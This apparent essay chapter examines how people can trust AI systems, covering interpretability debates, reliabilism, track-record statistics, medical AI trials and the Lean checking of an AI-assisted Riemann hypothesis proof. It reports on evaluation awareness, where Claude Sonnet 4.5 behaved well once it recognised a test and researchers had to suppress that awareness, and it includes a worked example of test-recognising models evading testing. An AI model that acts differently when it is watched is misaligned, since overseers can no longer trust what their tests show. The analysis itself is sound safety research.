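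Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view that year in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that the behaviour of such systems rarely reduces to mechanisms simple enough for a person to grasp. They recommended studying broad patterns of activity across a network instead of starting with its smallest parts. The comparison with genetics in Christopher Potts's reply to sceptics is partly persuasive, since genetics became useful long before anyone could say what each gene does. But it supports seeking partial understanding, and gives little reason to hope that a whole model can be reverse-engineered.

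By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing the most ambitious vision of interpretability as its main goal. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had already reported that the team's leader, Neel Nanda, considered it "probably dead". The team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it would choose problems by how much they matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and use whatever methods worked, whether or not they involved looking inside the model.

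The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving them, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity using few features. It later found that these scores were of little help in judging whether the features were useful. Concrete tests were more informative, and the results were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

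The main example of success in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become better at noticing that it was being tested, and behaved well when it noticed. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda emphasises that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

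This example strongly supports the view that understanding still matters, because ordinary testing gave the wrong answer and looking inside the model exposed the error. Finding the error also required very little understanding, since researchers only had to locate where the model's recognition of a test showed up, without explaining how the recognition worked. The correction was partial, so 8% should not be taken as the true rate.

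Commenters on the announcement disagreed about the new strategy. One objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a field that expects practical results from every project within ten years may miss the most important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda's team does not call ambitious work useless or rule out that it might succeed with more time and money.

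### Where the field stood in late 2026

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes a split between an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that is mostly interested in targeted fixes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the ambitious camp's best argument is that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures in future systems. The camp's supporters accept that current methods fail strict tests of whether an explanation is right, and they propose starting with looser tests and tightening them as methods improve.

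That argument is right that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden mechanism. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, one could still exist in the other 70%. In practice, the problem is worse because nobody can measure what percentage has been examined. With many tools, researchers also study a simpler stand-in for the model. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations, so the stand-in may lack a mechanism that the original has. The survey recommends that researchers report exactly which parts they searched and never simply write that no deception circuit exists.

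The survey, published in November 2026, is fairly pessimistic about whether explanations are keeping up. Training one of the more detailed kinds of stand-in for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and doing the same for the largest models is not yet feasible. Methods that need less computing work on large models but give only a coarse picture. The survey warns that the gap between what models can do and what people can analyse is widening, and it calls the assumption that understanding models makes them safer "largely untested". None of this suggests that Anthropic's 2027 goal is close.

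Using AI systems to label features and trace circuits might change the trend by removing the shortage of human analysts. Researchers might also change it by building models that are easier to read, such as networks trained so that most of their connection weights are zero. It is unclear whether either approach could lead to complete understanding, and people would still have to take in the results. Models might also become harder to read if developers select those that pass inspections of their internals, because training could then favour models that spread a computation over many parts or hide it among unrelated computations.

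The third premise therefore holds for complete explanations of whole models, and it seems to hold so far for detailed ones. It is much less clear whether it holds for explanations of particular things people want to know. Researchers found and removed awareness of being tested in a commercial model that was among the most capable of its time. They could not have done this a few years earlier.

The survey also reports that researchers have not agreed on whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if other methods could guarantee that a system is safe. Better training might remove many of the failures that researchers now have to look inside a model to find. According to the survey, internal analysis will likely remain indispensable in the near term because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss.

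### Teaching people what models know

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that we should expand what people know as well as fit explanations to what they already understand. If a model uses concepts that humans lack, translating them into existing human terms will lose what is new about them. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people and models should share new words for such concepts. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model a new word that let users control the length of its answers.

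Chess offered a way to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

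Four of the world's top grandmasters then solved a set of chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is direct evidence that people can learn some concepts they had not found for themselves. It is little evidence about alien concepts, because the researchers had filtered out concepts that seemed hard to teach. There were also only four participants, who were among the people in the world best able to learn new ideas about chess. They showed that they could find more of AlphaZero's moves, but they may not have been able to put the concept into words or tell when AlphaZero was applying it wrongly. An overseer would need to do both.

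Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can hold a conversation with the learner. In 2025, Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and others argued for agentic interpretability, in which a model actively helps a user understand it. Over several exchanges, the model forms a picture of what the user knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations accordingly. This might let explanations improve along with the models that give them. The approach gives up completeness for interaction, and the researchers concede that it suits high-stakes cases poorly if the model might be deceptive.

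Honest models can also mislead the people they teach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews research on models that explain themselves and finds that their explanations are often plausible but don't match their internal computations. Their training rewarded fluent, helpful text rather than accurate reports about themselves. They may also contradict themselves when someone rephrases the question. Extra training can help, and models trained to disclose hidden objectives have done so with high accuracy.

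Researchers can check some of these reports. To test a report that the model relied on a certain fact, they can alter the model's internal record of that fact and see whether its answer changes. But a report that the model has no hidden objective gives them nothing specific to alter, and the survey concludes that self-reports alone can't establish such a claim.

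## Trust from testing and track record

People who don't understand how a system works can still rely on it where they have seen it do well. Doctors have long relied on some drugs this way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades although nobody is sure why it works.

Doctors have also relied on plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They got cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

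Some writers conclude that favouring explainable medical AI over more accurate black boxes is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* tries to answer this charge, in part by arguing that clinicians may prefer systems they can understand, which gives designers a reason to build them. That reason would disappear if clinicians came to trust the black boxes.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

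Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most people, for example, trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) adapted the theory to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applied it to medical AI.

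They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, staff have good reason to believe that a dose is right. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, check that the results don't depend on a quirk of the model, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and draw on expert judgement.

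Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations alone could justify trust. Suppose a model diagnoses skin cancer and a second program produces a heatmap of the features behind the diagnosis. The doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the program that drew it may be as opaque as the model. This is a good argument against explanations from a separate program, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly.

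A high score alone doesn't make a system reliable either. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.95. When its makers assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing someone is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's only input was photographs of faces.

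This makes computational reliabilism more plausible but less of a substitute for understanding, because someone has to know enough about crime to see what is wrong with the classifier. Durán also leaves open how to weigh different kinds of evidence when they conflict. Durán and Jongsma write at one point that transparency is necessary for reliability. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find this hard to reconcile with the rest of Durán and Jongsma's argument.

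Durán and Jongsma think that a reliable prediction does not settle what to do. If a system correctly warns that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, two doctors who both say they are putting safety first may still choose differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because of the side effects.

### Whether running a model is enough

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that seeing how a model works inside is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. The argument uses a ladder of access:

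- **Level 0:** a person doesn't know that the model exists.
- **Level 1:** they know about it but can run it only in limited ways.
- **Level 2:** they can run it as often as they like, on any input.
- **Level 3:** they can also see how it reaches its answers.

Like Jacovi and Miller, Shen treats trust as trust in a contract. To decide whether to trust a model, people predict whether it will behave as the contract requires. Anyone at level 2 can collect evidence about any behaviour they care about, so level 3 isn't necessary. Inspection also isn't sufficient for complicated systems. Programmers test their code even after reading it carefully, and regulators want trials of a new drug however good the theory behind it.

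The first half of this argument follows almost directly from Shen's definitions, but they leave out the practical difficulty that being allowed to run a model on any input doesn't tell us which inputs it will meet in use. Shen gives the example of early medical models that did well on one hospital's data. Their developers concluded that the models would work at another hospital, but the evidence did not support that conclusion.

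Shen also concedes that looking inside a model can save a lot of testing. Researchers found that one image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so they could predict, before collecting any pictures without spoons, that it would miss the sauce in them. Inspection can also help people who haven't yet worked out what they want from a model, since someone may see that a model is unfair and only later identify the definition of fairness it violates.

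These examples all involve faults. Inspection can show that a model will fail on certain inputs by finding a single bad mechanism, but it can't show that the model will succeed, even if it finds dozens of sensible ones. Shen is therefore right that inspection can't replace testing, but testers who can also inspect the model will know better where to look.

### Models that people can read from the start

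Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants to avoid the choice between explaining a black box and trusting its record. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability, particularly for data with meaningful features such as age or number of arrests.

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes is just as accurate. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance that a COMPAS form has at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

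Rudin also points out that COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current charge is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who knows only that the tool predicts well can't tell whether to adjust its score for a very serious charge. This is a weakness of relying on track record alone, because people often have information that the model lacks and need to know what information it already uses.

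Interpreting a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which helped them correct the data and discard false assumptions about where it came from.

Rudin reported in 2018 never having encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. The strongest evidence for this comes from tables of meaningful data. Where a black box performs much better, insisting on a readable model leads to more accidents or missed diagnoses.

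### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

Nobody can trace a judge's decision through the judge's brain either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that people demand too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, then give a respectable reason for the decision. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but think AI should give the kind of reasons people give, such as the factors that counted most, rather than an account of its internals.

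Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans are just as opaque but rejects the conclusion. Human brains all work in roughly the same way, and people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems have different designs, data and goals, and they change quickly. For example, they may discriminate, and hide it, in new ways.

Hill's objection applies especially to track records. A patient who has seen many doctors has some idea of what to expect from the next one, but a good record for one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor. Developers can partly answer this objection by testing every new version as if it had no record.

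In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people, to defend a double standard. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's stability software, which pushed the nose down. One could say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That explanation resembles the reasons people give, but it omits that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which engineers needed to know. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign software much more easily than brains, and so bear more responsibility for how it works.

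They also argue that some networks' outputs have no human-like reasons behind them. An image classifier may recognise dogs by an arithmetic combination of pixels that doesn't correspond to anything a person could name.

The Boeing example shows what a good record can miss, since any number of flights with a working sensor would reveal little about what happens when it breaks. The example is persuasive about ordinary software, which engineers can read, but it doesn't show how to get a similar explanation of a trained network.

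### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

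*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that a system fails less than about 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million trials, they need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a system that answers ten million questions a day fails about ten times a day. That is acceptable if the failures are spelling mistakes, but not if they are instructions that kill someone.

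Running a program three million times may be easy, but someone also has to notice the failures. At one minute per answer, a person would need 50,000 hours to check them all, or about 25 years of full-time work. For some tasks, a computer could check the answers, but people would then need a reason to trust the checking program. Some researchers hope to estimate how often rare failures occur from a model's weights, without relying on samples.

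The formula also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use. A thousand nearly identical questions don't count as a thousand trials. Seeking out difficult cases is a better way to find rare failures, but testers can't then use the results to estimate the everyday failure rate. They also need some idea of what might go wrong to choose the cases.

### A screening trial and a fleet of cars

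Testing works well when failures are common enough to count. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, an AI system helped detect cancers and assigned each scan to one or two radiologists.

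Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, and radiologists had less reading to do with AI. Interval cancers are diagnosed between screenings and may include ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

This trial is strong evidence that testing can replace an understanding of the model. Women were assigned at random, the radiologists used the system on real patients, and the follow-up could reveal cancers that nobody had noticed on the scans. The result doesn't depend on anyone knowing how the AI recognises a tumour. But radiologists still read every scan, so it provides little evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

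Even with 106,000 women, the trial recorded few interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. They also imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers. Some of those might have surfaced later, and others might never have caused harm, which only longer follow-up could settle.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also has a large record, and it reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Injury crashes are common enough that a large fleet's record gives a good estimate of their rate, but it provides much less evidence about rare situations, such as a freeway closed for construction.

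If a fleet drives 270 million miles without a particular kind of accident, the 3/*n* rule only puts its rate below about one in 90 million miles. Even that limit would be too low if cars that share software also share mistakes, because their miles wouldn't be independent trials.

### When real use differs from the test

A system can also become less reliable without changing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear, the model rightly treats their address as a sign of severe cancer. When the factory closes five years later, the model keeps doing this, and some patients have surgery they don't need. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials could expose this. They add that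 many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change over time as they receive new data.

Moving a system to a new place can have a similar effect. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. According to Durán, it was successful in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Differences in local practice may explain some of the mismatch, but the American record was still a poor guide to how the system would do in those hospitals.

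Test results are less reliable for systems that can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does, and suppose it recognises 99.9% of tests. Testers will then see about one failure per 100,000 tests. After 3,000 tests they will probably have seen none, and they will report a failure rate below 0.1%, although the rate in real use is 1%.

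If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, more tests of the same kind would make testers more confident but no more likely to be right. They would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or they would have to look inside the model, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. They could also monitor real use, but then they would see the first failure only after it had affected someone.

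### Deciding which cases are similar

People who rely on a track record have to decide which past cases resemble the next one. Cases differ in many ways, and the record alone doesn't show which differences matter. Anyone who lets driverless cars onto freeways has to decide whether good driving on city streets is evidence that the cars will drive well on freeways. The developers who moved medical models between hospitals wrongly judged that the patients and equipment were similar enough.

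Often this takes knowledge of the world and very little knowledge of the model. In the factory example, only someone who knows that the factory caused cancer and has since closed would think to change the address in some patients' records and see whether the model's answers change. That check is easy and doesn't require looking inside the model.

In other cases, whether two inputs are similar depends on the model. Two photographs of horses may look alike to a person even though only one has the copyright tag that the prize-winning classifier relied on. A tester who doesn't know about the tag will expect a good record on tagged photographs to carry over to untagged ones. The problem is worse for language models because they accept almost any text, and nobody can list all the ways a new request might differ from earlier ones.

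## Proofs that computers check and no person has read

Unlike a track record, a mathematical proof covers every case, including those no one has tried. Long before 2026, computers had examined more than ten trillion zeros of the Riemann zeta function and found all of them where the Riemann hypothesis predicts. Mathematicians still considered the hypothesis unproved, because infinitely many zeros remained unchecked.

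In November 2026, a proof found by a mathematician using an AI system settled a mathematical question. Nobody, including the mathematician, understood the whole argument, but within about a day experts were confident it was correct because several programs had checked every step.

### How a program checks a proof

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert gave an exact definition of a proof, which Nesterov restates in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). A formal proof is a list of statements. Each one must either be an axiom, meaning a starting assumption from a fixed list, or follow from two earlier statements of the form "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*". The last statement is the theorem. For example:

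1. *P* (axiom)
2. If *P*, then *Q* (axiom)
3. *Q* (from 1 and 2)
4. If *Q*, then *R* (axiom)
5. *R* (from 3 and 4)

A proof checker is a program that tests each line mechanically. To test line 5, it checks whether lines 3, 4 and 5 fit the pattern. It needs no information about what *P*, *Q* and *R* mean or who wrote the list.

Finding such a list is much harder than checking one. If ten different lines could legally come next at every point, there are 10⁵⁰ possible lists of 50 lines, and someone has to find one that ends with the right statement. Checking a list takes only 50 steps, one per line. Similarly, in the mazes from the experiments on overreliance, following a path took much less effort than finding it. A checker can therefore be far simpler than whatever found the proof.

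Published proofs leave out steps that experts can fill in, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit a paper in Hilbert's format. Mathematicians write formal proofs with programs called proof assistants, of which Lean is the most popular. In Lean, each statement is a type, roughly a category of objects, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks a proof by confirming that the object has that type.

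The rest of Lean helps people write proofs, and mistakes there shouldn't matter, because the kernel checks the result. Unlike the person or AI system that found the proof, the kernel belongs to the trusted base, the small part of a checking procedure that must be right for the result to be believed.

### From the four-colour theorem to Kepler

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and spent more than a thousand hours of computer time checking them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning read it through and verify each step. He argued that people who believed the theorem were relying partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as they would with an experiment.

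In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof depended on long computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project to write it out as a formal proof, which took until 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the effort at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Other researchers have formalised the four-colour theorem.

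A formal proof does not make the argument surveyable, so Tymoczko's objection still applies to it. But Appel and Haken wrote their program for one problem, and anyone who doubted it had to study it for that problem alone. A proof checker is the same program for every theorem, so people can study it once and keep looking for its mistakes over many years.

AI has since taken over most of this labour. An AI system reads an ordinary proof and writes the formal one, a process researchers call autoformalisation. According to Hales, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

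### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals 0, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the others have real part ½, and thousands of published results assume he was right.

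On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, and came with a four-page note but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the note gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November and mentions the mathematics only in fragments. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Claude had helped him draft a prose version, but he did not publish it because it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

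The note alone would have convinced nobody. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who thought it seemed like the work of an insane person and added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

In ordinary notation, the theorem is:

For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any *n* = 0, 1, 2, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

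Alpöge also released proofs of four related theorems. One is the same hypothesis written slightly differently, and three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By the evening of the release, these had succeeded:

| Check | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
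|---|---|
| Lean compiles all the files without errors | 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel rechecks every file | about 18:17 |
| nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, accepts the proof | 19:05 |
| con-leche, a checker with its own correctness proof, accepts the proof | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, another checker, accepts every file | about 21:55 |

Alpöge and Claude had spent about six weeks on the proof. Con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine.

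Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anyone with a large enough computer could repeat them, which matters because it would be worrying if the only evidence for Claude's proof came from checks that Claude had run. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement on 21 November by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, reports that dozens of people have compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The communities expressed full confidence that the proof was correct.

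People can evidently read a long proof without knowing whether it is right. On the day Alpöge's proof was released, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and another mathematician had been reading for months. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

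The joint statement relied on four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match what people mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three. The question about meaning needs a person.

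### What the statement means

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive numbers, but in Lean zero counts as a natural number. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, since a statement can be well formed without being true, but would not accept a proof of it.

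This mistake is fairly harmless, since anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail and find out why. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) made one on purpose in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the sum equal the target with the requirement that the sum minus the target equal 0. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. So the primes 3 and 3 pass the test for 20, since 6 − 20 = 0, and they pass it for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true, but the statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

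Alpöge used a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before there was a proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each condition in the definition does. Without the condition that excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement would be false, because those numbers are also zeros of the zeta function but don't have real part ½.

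The first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not include the condition *s* ≠ 1, which was added after Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out a problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. If that value had happened to be 0, the original statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers. The value isn't 0, so the condition makes no difference, but to see that it might have, someone had to know both how Lean treats undefined values and what the zeta function does at 1.

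People can also test a statement by deriving something from it that is easier to read. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with earlier formal work, yields Robin's inequality, which mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality is

σ(*n*) < *e*^γ · *n* · ln ln *n*, for every whole number *n* > 5040,

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n* and γ is a constant, about 0.577. Someone who doesn't trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this instead, since it needs only divisors and logarithms. A faulty definition of the zeta function would be unlikely to produce it.

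Other statements take far more reading to check. When Buzzard wrote the post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib. The company Axiom had just announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's exceptional cases.

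Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence for this statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. This reasoning works for errors that make a statement too strong, like the one in the Fermat example, but not for errors that make one too weak, like the one Karazoupis made with Goldbach's conjecture. If someone defined one of the groups so loosely that other groups also fitted, the theorem might only become easier to prove.

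Sometimes the formal code that comes with a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, or 13%, the code did not state the main theorem of the paper, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could wrongly assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

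A Lean proof may also differ greatly from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. To get its code to compile, an AI system may replace a faulty step in the written proof with a different argument. The check then supports the theorem but not the written proof. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because Alpöge had published no written proof.

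Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that this problem is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but it is not much of an obstacle when a few experts can discuss what one short statement means.

### Whether the code proves the statement

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile the code. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer in case it deleted his files.

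A successful compile doesn't guarantee that the main theorem has been proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks people to confirm that the build includes the file with that theorem, since Lean doesn't check files it doesn't compile. Code can also interfere with what Lean displays. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a flaw in how Lean cut up strings of text. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits used it to make a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's theorem appear with Lean's usual marks of approval. The flaw was outside the kernel, so the kernel's rules weren't at fault.

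Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with this flaw. This is one reason it mattered that people also exported the proof. An export is a file that lists every definition and step as plain data, so other programs can check the proof without running any code its author wrote.

The people checking the proof still had to make sure that its main theorem was the right one. Someone could hide a new definition of the zeta function in 17 million lines and then prove an easy fact about the redefined function instead. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two programs, Lean's `comparator` and a mode of con-leche, confirmed that this statement, including everything it depends on, matched the theorem in Alpöge's files. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were identical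 to the official ones.

A dishonest author could also add the conclusion as an axiom, or use the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list for the Riemann hypothesis contained only Lean's three standard ones. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks separately and reported the same results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

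### The bug in Lean's kernel

All of this assumes that the kernel is right. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI help. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the disproof.

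The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains the bug. When certain nested definitions had a parameter that the rest of the definition never used, the kernel dropped the parameter before checking whether it made sense. A malformed expression there could go undetected, and someone could use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows in standard logic. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the bug on 28 July. De Moura's team published a fix an hour later.

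Nanoda had an unrelated bug instead of this one. Its developer had fixed that bug a week earlier, and Kumar's proof passed only because he had used an old version. The proof exploited both bugs at once. The spot that the kernel skipped held an expression that the old nanoda would let through. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

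Running several checkers therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In that case, if two checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting some false proof, the chance that both would accept it would be 1 in 10,000. But checkers can share a design, and a false proof can exploit different bugs in different checkers.

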